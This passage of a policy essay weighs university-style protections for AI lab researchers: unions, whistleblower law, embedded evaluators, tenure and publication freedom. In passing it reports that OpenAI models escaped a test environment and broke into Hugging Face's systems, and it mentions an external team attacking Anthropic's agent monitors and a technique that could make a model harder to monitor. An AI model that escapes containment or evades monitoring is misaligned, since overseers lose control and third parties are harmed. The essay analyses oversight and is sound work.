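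If Google agreed to such a right, the unions could have it written into each researcher's employment contract, and a court could enforce it. Most senates cannot offer comparable protection. The right would protect the researcher's conscience, but it might not stop the project, because Google could give the work to someone else.

A union is also poorly suited to a dispute about one model. Six months passed between the request for recognition and the application to the committee, but a release decision may take a few weeks. A union has to please a majority of its members, and most of them may care more about pay than about a flaw in a safety test. Prospect, a different union that Google has just allowed to recruit in its British offices, wants a say over pay, flexible working and how the company rolls out AI, according to *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026). A senate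 committee that understood the test could review a single researcher's evidence within days.

One researcher acting alone has already led DeepMind to reconsider its employment terms, but she had to give up her job first. Sofia Liguori, who had supported the union, resigned over the military contracts and published the company's employment agreement, which barred researchers from disparaging DeepMind for life. Steinhorn reports that the company is now looking to amend that clause retroactively.

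### Could American researchers have both a union and a senate?

Professors at private American universities can lose their right to a union if their senate is strong. In *NLRB v. Yeshiva University* (1980), the Supreme Court considered a New York university that had refused to bargain with its faculty's union. The National Labor Relations Act gives most private employees the right to bargain collectively, but courts exclude managers, reasoning that employers are entitled to their managers' loyalty.

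The Court held, by five votes to four, that Yeshiva's full-time professors were managers. They decided which courses to offer and how to teach and grade them, and in effect they chose which students to admit and graduate. Justice Lewis Powell wrote that in industrial terms they determined the product, the terms of sale and the customers. Yeshiva's administrators could overrule them but seldom did, so this veto did not change the Court's conclusion. Justice William Brennan argued in dissent that a university follows its professors' advice because they are experts, and that this does not make them its agents.

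The research senate in the charter looks uncomfortably similar to the faculty at Yeshiva. It would decide whether safety evidence was good enough, and executives would rarely overrule it. By holding up a release, it would also affect what the company sells and when.

Researchers would have some good replies. Powell accepted that professionals do not become managers just by using their judgement on the projects they are assigned, and checking a colleague's test is arguably work of that kind. Most researchers would elect the senate but not sit on it. In *Pacific Lutheran University* (2014), the National Labor Relations Board, which hears these cases first, also required the university to prove that professors actually controlled decisions or made recommendations that administrators almost always followed. It gave most weight to decisions about academic programmes, enrolment and finances. A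 senate limited to safety evidence might well leave researchers' union rights intact, but one that helped to set prices or release dates would put those rights at much greater risk.

If researchers lost the case, they would lose both the union and the legal protection for complaining together about their working conditions. The same act gives employees that protection whether or not they have a union, but it excludes managers. A senate could therefore make it easier to punish the researchers who elect it.

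A company with a weak senate could instead violate the act's ban on dominating or supporting a labour organisation. The act defines that term broadly enough to include a committee that the company sets up to discuss pay or grievances with managers. The board applied this rule to an Indiana manufacturer's employee committees in *Electromation* (1992). A senate that only discussed test results would be safe, but one that also made recommendations about dismissals might not be.

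Unions and senates can coexist. Many professors at public universities in New York and New Jersey, which the National Labor Relations Act does not cover, have both. The act does not cover DeepMind's London staff either. But even a recognised union in California probably could not force a company to bargain over a model's release. In *First National Maintenance v. NLRB* (1981), the Supreme Court held that an employer did not have to bargain over closing part of its business for economic reasons, though it did have to bargain over the effects on workers. The decision to sell a new model seems even further from the terms of employment than such a closure.

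### What whistleblower law covers

Whistleblower law can protect a researcher even if no colleague supports them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* noted that existing American protection is generally weaker for private-sector employees, although private companies build most of the models. California has since passed a law, the European Union has extended its general whistleblower rules to AI, and members of Congress have proposed a federal law.

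| | California's SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | EU rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Status | In force since January 2026 | A bill, introduced in May 2025 | The 2019 Whistleblower Directive, extended to breaches of the AI Act from August 2026 |
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and contractors | Employees, former employees, contractors, job applicants and others who learn of a breach through work |
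| What they may report | Violations of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk | Violations of federal law, some security lapses, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Breaches of the AI Act and of other listed EU laws |
| To whom | California's attorney general, federal authorities, and people in the company with authority over them or power to investigate | Federal regulators, the US attorney general, Congress and supervisors | The employer and public authorities, or the public in limited circumstances |
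| Remedy | An injunction and legal fees | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages | Interim relief and compensation under national law |

If Congress does not pass the federal bill before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

SB 53 makes companies' voluntary promises more valuable by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so an employee who reports a breach of the framework is reporting a breach of the law. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A university has to meet the same standard of proof at a tenure hearing.

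But a company can also protect itself by promising less in its framework. An evaluator might think her colleagues ended a biological weapons test too early. If the framework required two weeks of testing and her manager stopped after three days, she can report a violation. If the framework left the length to the manager, nobody has broken a rule, and she has to rely on the provision about danger from a catastrophic risk, which California defines as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. She needs only reasonable cause to believe that such a danger exists, but her complaint is that the test was too short to show whether it does.

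*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* discusses this difficulty as it applies to federal contractors. Experts disagree so much about the nature and timing of AI risks that a "substantial and specific danger" may be hard to prove. The paper mentions a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. This would cover the evaluator, but it would also cover many ordinary disagreements, which is presumably why legislators have been slow to adopt it.

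The complaints of DeepMind's staff would mostly fall outside these laws too. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes, and California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. British whistleblower law is somewhat more generous, protecting workers who reasonably believe they are revealing a danger to someone's health or safety, even if nobody has broken the law. A researcher in London could try to use it, but would still have to persuade a tribunal that the disclosure met the test.

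SB 53 also leaves out many of the people who might notice a problem. A researcher who trains models and finds something alarming may not be "responsible" for assessing risk, and would then have to rely on California's general law, which protects reports of illegal conduct.

Legal protection does not reliably prevent retaliation. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examined a random sample from lists of well-known whistleblowers between 1978 and 2020. Between 57 and 67 per cent of them suffered retaliation, and between 43 and 57 per cent suffered damage to their careers, with the ranges reflecting missing information. Famous cases are probably worse than average, and the study cannot show how much the law helps because it does not compare whistleblowers who had legal protection with those who did not.

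Beri and Baker recommend paying whistleblowers a share of any penalty, perhaps the 10 to 30 per cent that American financial regulators pay. This would be a weak incentive under SB 53, where the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A whistleblower would get at most $300,000 per violation, while many researchers at frontier developers hold equity worth millions.

A company cannot repeal a statute, and an employee can use one without asking the company for permission. But a statute mostly works after the event. A court may compensate a researcher two years after a release, whereas a senate could have considered the objection before the release, even if everything was legal.

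### Evaluators inside the company

The newest of these checks is the embedded assessor, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how it began. In March 2026 one employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI after its models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The assessors could not query the model involved, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

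In September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators employee-like access. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and publish their conclusions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic has no veto over what METR publishes, though EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) says it can require redactions of some sensitive findings.

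OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms differ, and the table compares METR's position at Anthropic with the two OpenAI agreements whose terms are best known. It draws on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

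| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duration | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Employee-like, including internal tools | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models and selected alignment tests |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it for some sensitive findings | OpenAI may request it for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |
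| Publication | METR publishes its risk assessments | Two reports | One report, with no results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

OpenAI's other two agreements are also limited in scope. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work.

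OpenAI's terms matter most for dissent when they govern conversations with staff. Apollo may not publish anything based on a discussion with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to other employees and that it expected to deepen the arrangements over time.

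Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. By early December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, had also complained, writing that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment to cover "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Researchers at Nightingale said the limits could leave Apollo unable to reach a definite finding (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026).

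Whoever is right, the public learned of the disagreement within weeks because Apollo had negotiated a right to discuss its working conditions. An employee who made the same complaint publicly would risk breaching a confidentiality agreement.

A month before the terms of Anthropic's arrangement came out, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check on the company. METR has about 35 employees and says that some of them have strong social ties to people at AI companies. It takes no cash from developers but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money. Gyges also objected to Anthropic's comparison with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, because a bank cannot ask its supervisors to leave.

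The point about banks is the hardest to answer, since more access doesn't fix it. The worry about friendship is reasonable, but METR has so far been willing to publish uncomfortable results. NPR reported that METR's recent findings on how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up its model development had alarmed people in the field and led to calls for regulation.

Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a senior employee accountable for the company's response. They say unresolved serious concerns should go to the company's board or a similar body, and eventually to a government agency. They also point to SB 315, an Illinois law that requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. A company could not cancel the audit in a bad year. But the auditor examines whether the company has met the law's requirements,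 so a release that is lawful but unwise could pass.

The great advantage of outside assessors over a senate is that they need not own shares in the company or hope for promotion there. They can also tell the public what they found. But they see only what the company agrees to show them, and they leave when their work is done. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in decisions. None of the assessors has a vote on a release, whereas a senate would have a formal role in the decision. Its members would also hear over lunch what worried their colleagues.

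Transluce, an outside assessor, can now take a dispute directly to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, and the committee will receive its report without redactions. AIWI noted that OpenAI employees have no such direct path.

Assessors still depend on employees for tips, but under Apollo's terms OpenAI will find out if a researcher who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo. Few researchers would do so without some protection against dismissal.

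## Would protection from dismissal make dissent safer and more useful?

Part (a) of the charter would let a company dismiss a researcher only for a cause it could prove to elected colleagues. Universities adopted such rules mostly to stop trustees from punishing unwelcome conclusions. That reason applies easily to an AI developer, whose evaluators may have to report that a valuable model is dangerous. But economists have also offered explanations for tenure that have little to do with free speech, and some of these apply less well to AI developers.

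The best-known explanation for tenure concerns hiring. Carmichael (1988), in *Incentives in Academics*, modelled a university department whose administrators must rely on its current professors to identify the best candidates. Suppose a department of five is hiring a sixth member, and the dean may later cut the weakest member's post. The professor ranked fifth then has a good reason to recommend somebody mediocre. With tenure, a brilliant newcomer does not threaten anyone's job, so the professor can be honest. On this view, tenure is "a necessary evil", as a law blog post, *Tenure and Faculty Self-Selection* (2010), put it.

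Carmichael's model also fits the way universities sometimes cut costs in a budget crisis, which is to close a whole department. If a dean dismissed only the weakest members instead, faculty would again have reason to fear good colleagues.

AI developers have only a mild form of this problem. Many of their leaders are researchers who can judge candidates themselves, staff own shares that gain value when the company hires well, and a growing company rarely has to choose between an old employee and a new one. The problem could get worse as AI systems take over more research. A researcher who has to report whether a new system can do her team's work is in much the same position as Carmichael's professor, and she might be tempted to understate what it can do.

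*Do Economists Swing for the Fences after Tenure?* (Brogaard, Engelberg and Van Wesep, 2018) lists further explanations for tenure. One is that an ambitious project that fails looks a lot like laziness, so people will attempt such projects only if failure cannot cost them their jobs. This applies quite well to safety research. An evaluator who spends three months looking for a dangerous ability and finds nothing may have done excellent work, but a manager can see it as a wasted quarter. Another explanation is that tenured professors have a lasting stake in their university and so a reason to watch its leaders. AI researchers' shares give them a similar stake, but mostly in the company's value.

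In *The Efficiency of Tenure Contracts in Academic Employment*, Cater, Lew and Pivato (2017) doubt that tenure exists to compensate professors for risky work. They argue that other employers also have risk-averse staff with unpredictable results, and manage without promising to forgive very poor performance. Cater, Lew and Pivato also ask why universities have been moving away from tenure if it benefits them so much, and an AI company would probably ask the same question.

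### What happens to people who get tenure

Most research on tenure measures publications, which are weak evidence about dissent. But this research is relevant to the obvious objection to part (a), that people who are hard to dismiss will stop trying.

Brogaard and colleagues collected data on the careers of 2,763 academics who had worked in leading American economics and finance departments between 1996 and 2014. Their main analysis follows 980 who received tenure before 2004, from five years before tenure to ten years after. Publications peaked around the tenure decision, fell by about 30 per cent over the next two years, and then fell by another 15 per cent over the following eight. "Homeruns", or papers in the most cited tenth for their year, fell by 30 per cent and then by another 35 per cent. Together, these declines left the average academic publishing about 40 per cent fewer papers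 after a decade, and less than half as many homeruns.

Some of the early fall is expected, because universities grant tenure just after people have done unusually well. The later fall is harder to explain. Brogaard and colleagues found the same peak among people who got tenure after five, six or seven years, so age alone does not account for it. Extra committee work is not a good explanation either, because busy economists would presumably drop their least promising papers first, yet publications in the least cited tenth became more common.

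Economists' output after tenure is a poor guide to that of other researchers. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng et al., 2024) followed 12,611 academics in 15 disciplines for five years before and after tenure. Output fell after tenure in economics, business, mathematics, sociology and political science, but stayed close to its peak in the other ten disciplines, which mostly organise research around laboratories. Very few academics in any discipline stopped publishing.

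AI research resembles laboratory science more than economics, with large teams and expensive shared equipment, so part (a) probably wouldn't produce many idle researchers. But a tenured biologist still has to win grants, unlike a company researcher. A company would need a similar incentive, such as bonuses and new share awards, which it could also withhold to punish a critic.

The two studies disagree about whether academics take more risks after tenure. Someone who takes more risks should produce more great successes and more failures. Brogaard and colleagues found only more failures and concluded that economists became less adventurous. Tripodi and colleagues examined the content of the work and found that it became more novel after tenure, even as fewer papers reached the top 5 per cent for citations. About two thirds of academics took up at least one new topic in the five years after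 tenure, and almost none abandoned all their old ones. Citations may be a bad measure of risk, because unusual work often finds a small audience. If that is right, researchers protected from dismissal would be useful for exploring dangers that nobody else is studying, but a manager who counted visible results would see a decline.

Neither study can show what the same people would have done without tenure, and neither asked whether they criticised their employers more.

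The survey evidence on whether tenure helps professors speak out is discouraging. In *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* (2024), Clark and colleagues surveyed 470 professors about controversial claims in their field. Tenured professors reported as much self-censorship as untenured ones and were as afraid of the consequences, including losing their jobs. Almost all the professors worried about social sanctions. The survey covered only one discipline and asked about taboo research conclusions rather than complaints about an employer. Still, tenure does not protect people from their colleagues' disapproval. At an AI company, someone who delays a release may also face disapproval from colleagues who lose money because of the delay.

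This matters a lot for Saunders's hope that outsiders could learn from researchers' silence. Suppose a company has 100 researchers. If its new model is dangerous, ten of them notice, and if it is safe, two wrongly believe it is dangerous. Each worried researcher decides separately whether to object.

| Chance that a worried researcher objects | Chance of complete silence if the model is dangerous | Chance of complete silence if it is safe |
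| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 per cent | 60 per cent | 90 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 0.1 per cent | 25 per cent |

When researchers are afraid to speak up, they are likely to stay silent whether or not the model is dangerous, so their silence is weak evidence of safety. It becomes strong evidence when half of the worried researchers speak up. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate what part (a) has to achieve, which is to get more worried researchers to speak up. If protected AI researchers were as cautious as tenured psychologists, the company would stay close to the top row, where silence is weak evidence.

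### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni around 1 October 2026, when the Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals. All three worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR's review of the incident. Balesni was also working with other companies on commitments to keep models "monitorable", so that people can spot misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

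OpenAI said at the time that they had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. On 8 October they published their letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, and each also posted a separate account on social media. The table combines the letter with reporting by Huo and by Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

| | Reason the researcher reports hearing from OpenAI | The researcher's answer |
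| --- | --- | --- |
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing | Talking to METR was his job, and the company was still developing its policies for the investigation |
| Balesni | Talking too much to outside safety organisations, with a hint that he had leaked intellectual property | He never shared any. He removed sensitive details, checked with his managers and discussed the work with directors and senior executives |
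| Wang | Accessing an executive's email | The company gave her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes |

Korbak said that after a short meeting with the head of safety, a security guard took his badge and walked him out. Balesni called the stated reasons a pretext and said he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

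Korbak and colleagues also answered rumours that they said were circulating among staff. They denied being the source of an article in The Information about a technique that might make OpenAI's Astra model harder to monitor, and said the article had damaged their work. They had also heard of an allegation about a shared board-level memo, but said nobody at OpenAI had ever raised the allegation with them.

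OpenAI replied on 9 October that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told NPR that all three had broken the rules more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, an unnamed research leader wrote that OpenAI strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations and did not dismiss people for raising concerns.

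The two accounts are at least partly compatible. OpenAI could have found real violations by people it also considered inconvenient. Its comment to NPR implies that their dealings with the evaluator were at least part of the case against them, which partly supports what Korbak says he heard. The company called its policies clear, while the researchers said that nobody had investigated such an incident before and that the rules were changing as they worked. OpenAI has published neither the rules nor the violations, so outsiders can't tell who is right. They also don't know whether colleagues who did similar things kept their jobs. METR, which might have known something about Korbak's case, declined to comment.

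OpenAI has had similar disputes before. In 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety, and Pavel Izmailov, who had spent time on the safety team, for alleged leaking. Woo and Palazzolo could not establish what the two researchers had allegedly leaked (*OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*). Two months later, Aschenbrenner said that he had shared a planning document with outside researchers for comment, and that a memo he had sent to the board about weak security had counted against him. Mowshowitz discussed his account in *OpenAI #8*.

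In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed a senior safety executive who opposed its plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. According to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*, OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, and she called the allegation "absolutely false". In each of these cases, the company gave a reason unrelated to dissent, the employee disputed it, and no independent party published a finding.

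### The same cases under university rules

Under the university procedure, someone at OpenAI would first have had to discuss the problem with each researcher and look for a settlement. Wang's case might have ended there, because email logs would show which messages she opened and requests to the IT department would show whether she had asked for her access to be removed.

If talking had failed, each researcher would have received specific written charges before a hearing. Korbak would have learned which messages to METR were the problem. OpenAI would have had to include the allegation about the board memo in the charges or drop it. It would also have had to produce the policies in force when Korbak sent the messages and prove the violation by clear and convincing evidence. Balesni could have asked executives to confirm that they knew about his work with other companies.

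The researchers would also have kept their salaries while they waited. OpenAI could reasonably have suspended their access to secret material if it truly suspected a leak. But an AI company could claim an immediate threat, which is what justifies a suspension, in nearly every dispute over information, while a university can seldom show one. Researchers would then be suspended during the weeks when their objections to a release mattered most.

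A hearing would probably have helped the people who stayed even more than the three who left. Korbak and colleagues wrote that if behaviour that was normal last month is now a reason for dismissal, everyone has to guess where the line is. A written finding would have told staff what the three had done wrong, even if the three had lost the hearing. OpenAI has since specified some of what is allowed in its rules on how employees may talk to Apollo Research. These rules are clearer, but more restrictive than what the three had asked for.

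A committee could only have applied OpenAI's rules, not settled how open a safety researcher ought to be with outside evaluators. If the rules were unclear, it would have had to decide who should bear the consequences. It would also have struggled to establish OpenAI's motive. To show that the company was punishing dissent, the researchers would need to find colleagues who had shared similar information without punishment, and OpenAI might refuse to open those files.

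OpenAI also argues that it cannot do its work "without a high degree of trust". A committee can find that someone broke no rule, but it can't make executives trust that person with the next investigation. The public might still have learned very little, because much of the evidence would have been confidential. The board could also have dismissed all three in the end, as a university's board can.

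The charter might not have covered Wang and Balesni anyway. Wang returned to OpenAI in 2025, and Balesni joined after co-founding Apollo Research in 2023, so neither could have finished the seven-year probation the AAUP allows. Forlini describes Wang as a program manager, so the company might also have argued that she was not a researcher. One year seems about the longest probation that makes sense for AI researchers.

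### Reorganisation as a way around the rule

A company can also remove a critic's influence without dismissing anyone. In early 2026 OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team, which promoted the company's stated aim of benefiting all of humanity, and moved the team's seven employees to other teams. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". Later that year OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models.

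There can be good reasons for such changes. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* explained that a central risk team can become a place where warnings are filed and forgotten, and that specialists in biology and cybersecurity may achieve more working beside the engineers who build the systems. Part (a) would not prevent a reorganisation, whatever its motive. A rule that prevented reorganisations would stop managers from fixing badly organised teams. A narrower rule seems workable. It would bar a company from moving an evaluator off a model while an objection to that model was still open.

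### Leaving as a form of dissent

Researchers without protection from dismissal can still resign, and several did so publicly in 2026. In February, one left OpenAI after two years because she thought its plan for advertising in ChatGPT could lead it to manipulate users, and she explained her reasons in the New York Times. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers left both OpenAI and Anthropic in the same week.

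Jacob Coxon's post on X about his resignation from Anthropic in September had more than 115 million views within days. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited it with getting three senators from opposite sides of the AI debate to support the same bill. No internal channel could have reached that many people or won that support.

Coxon's post carried weight partly because he gave up equity to leave Anthropic. *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) reported that he left after four months, two months before he would have received his first shares. He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's valuation. He kept his shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, so he could afford to give up the Anthropic shares more easily than most people four months into a job.

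Protection from dismissal would make complaints less risky and therefore less convincing, because a listener who knows that the speaker risked nothing may treat the complaint as grumbling. This is a real drawback of part (a), but resignation shows only how strongly someone feels. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety but worried about what competition would make it do later. His warning was about the whole industry and gave an engineer no particular test to repeat. A researcher who stays can point to a specific test and look at the results when someone repeats it.

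Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, showed that people can sometimes do both. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan. He did not have tenure, but he held a senior position in a field where experienced people are scarce.

### Who can afford to object

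For the most sought-after researchers, dismissal is hardly a threat. In January 2026 Thinking Machines, a start-up led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, dismissed its co-founder Barret Zoph. Murati reportedly told staff he was dismissed for "unethical conduct". According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI announced the same day that it was hiring him and two of his colleagues, and said the move had been under way for several weeks. If a rival will hire someone on the day they lose their job, a hearing before elected peers adds little to their security.

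Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* describes how leading companies keep hiring from the same small pool. Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left Google for Anthropic within about a month of each other. Losing such people interrupts projects and unsettles their remaining colleagues. But the researchers Axios described wanted computing power, influence over what gets built and the freedom to choose their own technical approach, so those with the most leverage may not use it to promote safety.

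Programme managers, junior staff and evaluators whose best work is secret have fewer options. Someone who has just joined may have no vested shares. A foreign researcher on an H-1B work visa generally has at most 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor or leave the United States. A dismissal for mishandling information is especially damaging in an industry that depends on secrets, because another company would take a risk in hiring the person even if the accusation was false.

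Leverage also fails when researchers object to something every company does. An evaluator who thinks all the frontier developers test their models too quickly gains nothing by moving from one to another. And if automation weakens researchers' bargaining power, even those most in demand today may eventually want a contract that protects them.

Part (a) would therefore most help the people whom executives have the least reason to fear losing. This counts in its favour, but is also a reason companies are unlikely to offer it without pressure. Star employees can already get what they want by negotiating privately, and have little need to bargain for everybody else.

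### Permanent posts, fixed terms and severance

It would be odd for a company that may not need human researchers in ten years to promise them permanent posts. Two cheaper arrangements could give some of the same protection.

One option is to pay people who lose their jobs. Suppose an evaluator earns $400,000 a year and has $3 million in unvested shares. A year's salary, which the AAUP recommends for most dismissed tenured professors, would replace only about 12 per cent of the $3.4 million at stake. For the evaluator to be able to afford to dissent, the company would also have to let the shares vest whenever it dismissed someone without proving cause.

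That would protect the evaluator, but the company could still dismiss them to end their objection. If a release is worth billions of dollars, $3.4 million is a small price for removing the person delaying it. Universities also pay tenured professors to leave, but a professor can refuse the money and stay. With severance, the company sets the amount in advance and the researcher has to accept it.

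The other arrangement is a fixed term during which the company can dismiss someone only for cause. This would suit a fast-changing field, because the company would not have to keep paying people whose skills were out of date. But an evaluator who wants another contract has a reason to be agreeable, and the company can decline to renew a critic's contract without giving a reason.

The European Central Bank avoids this by appointing Executive Board members to single eight-year terms. An AI company could appoint its senior evaluators for one nonrenewable term of perhaps four years, with their shares vesting on a fixed schedule that no manager could change. They might still soften their findings near the end of the term to please a future employer, which could well be another AI company, so it would be sensible to guarantee them a year's pay after they leave.

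A mix of protections would probably work better than tenure for everybody. Senior evaluators would have single fixed terms, because their independence matters most and there are few of them. Other staff facing dismissal would get written charges and a hearing before peers, and would receive their shares if the company failed to prove its case. This would cost much less than permanent posts. The protections for other staff would have applied to Korbak, Wang and Balesni, however recently they had joined.

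## Can researchers speak and publish freely about secret work?

Even an evaluator whom the company cannot easily dismiss may be unable to tell outsiders what she found. Part (b) of the charter would let her publish unless the company refused in writing with reasons, and she could appeal a refusal. How much freedom this gives her depends on which reasons for refusal are valid.

### Four reasons for withholding a paper

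A company may hold back research to protect trade secrets, to keep intruders out of its systems, to avoid teaching people how to do harm, or to avoid embarrassment. Universities have faced all four reasons, usually when a company or the government funded the work.

| Reason | Example at an AI developer | Usual position of American universities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trade secrets | A training method that a rival could copy | A sponsor may delay a paper for a month or a few, to apply for patents or remove its confidential data |
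| Security | An unrepaired weakness in the systems that guard a model | Many refuse classified projects on campus, and some run them in separate laboratories |
| Hazardous content | Wording that gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent | Authors may remove details in rare cases, preferably after outside experts have looked |
| Embarrassment | A test in which a rival's model did better | Not a valid reason |

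University practice is a poor fit for trade secrets because sponsors can delay publication only temporarily, while an AI developer's secrets can stay valuable for years. A university would probably not accept a publication ban that lasted as long as the secret did. Stanford HAI, which publishes the annual AI Index, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, size or training time of several of their largest systems. But a researcher can usually report that a model failed a test without explaining how the company trained it.

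Security reasons for secrecy tend to expire. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, normally gives the software's maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. An AI company could apply the same rule to papers about its own weaknesses.

In the best-known dispute over hazardous content, a US government advisory board in late 2011 asked two teams that had made bird flu spread between ferrets to leave their methods out of their papers. Nobody had a workable system for giving the missing details to the scientists who needed them. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions and recommended publishing both in full, one unanimously and the other by twelve votes to six. Redaction needs someone to keep the removed text and decide who may read it, and experts who have read everything may still disagree about whether to publish.

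Universities reject embarrassment in principle as a reason to block publication, but they have not always defended researchers whose findings embarrassed a sponsor. Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, found that cheaper thyroid drugs worked as well as the brand sold by Boots, which had paid for her study. Her contract barred publication without the company's consent. Boots said the study was flawed, and the university would not defend her in court. She withdrew the paper in 1995, after a leading medical journal had accepted it, and it appeared two years later.

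Boots objected to the quality of the work, and a company can make that objection to almost any paper it dislikes. For university research, the journal's reviewers judge quality, and an author rejected by one journal can try another.

California's SB 53 lets a large developer redact parts of the safety documents it must publish, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Avoiding embarrassment is not one of the permitted reasons. The developer has to describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. The law covers the company's documents, not its researchers' papers, but part (b) could use the same list of reasons.

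### Google and Timnit Gebru

Officially, Google's dispute with Gebru was about the quality of a paper she co-wrote on the risks of large language models. Vice reported that she and her co-authors submitted it for internal review on 7 October 2020 and received approval the next day. Managers later told them to withdraw it. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI division, said research teams had to allow two weeks for review. A staff group cited data from earlier reviews to dispute this.

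Dean accused the paper of ignoring relevant research, including work on making models more efficient and less biased, according to Information Age. He also said that pointing out risks without ways to mitigate them "misses the mark". A conference reviewer might make the same comments. The conference's reviewers accepted the paper, and it appeared in March 2021.

Gebru answered with conditions for staying. DIGIT quotes Dean as saying that she wanted the exact feedback and the name of everyone Google had consulted, and would otherwise work out a date to leave. Google treated this as a resignation. Gebru said she had asked to discuss the date after her holiday, and MIT Technology Review (2020) reported that the company cut off her email before she returned. Kahn (2020), in *Backlash against Google grows over firing of prominent Black A.I. researcher*, adds that, besides the paper, managers objected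 to a message in which she had accused Google of giving lip service to diversity.

Under university practice, an author normally sees the reviewers' comments but not their names, so Gebru would have received half of what she asked for. Part (b) could follow the same rule, though someone at the company would have to sign the refusal.

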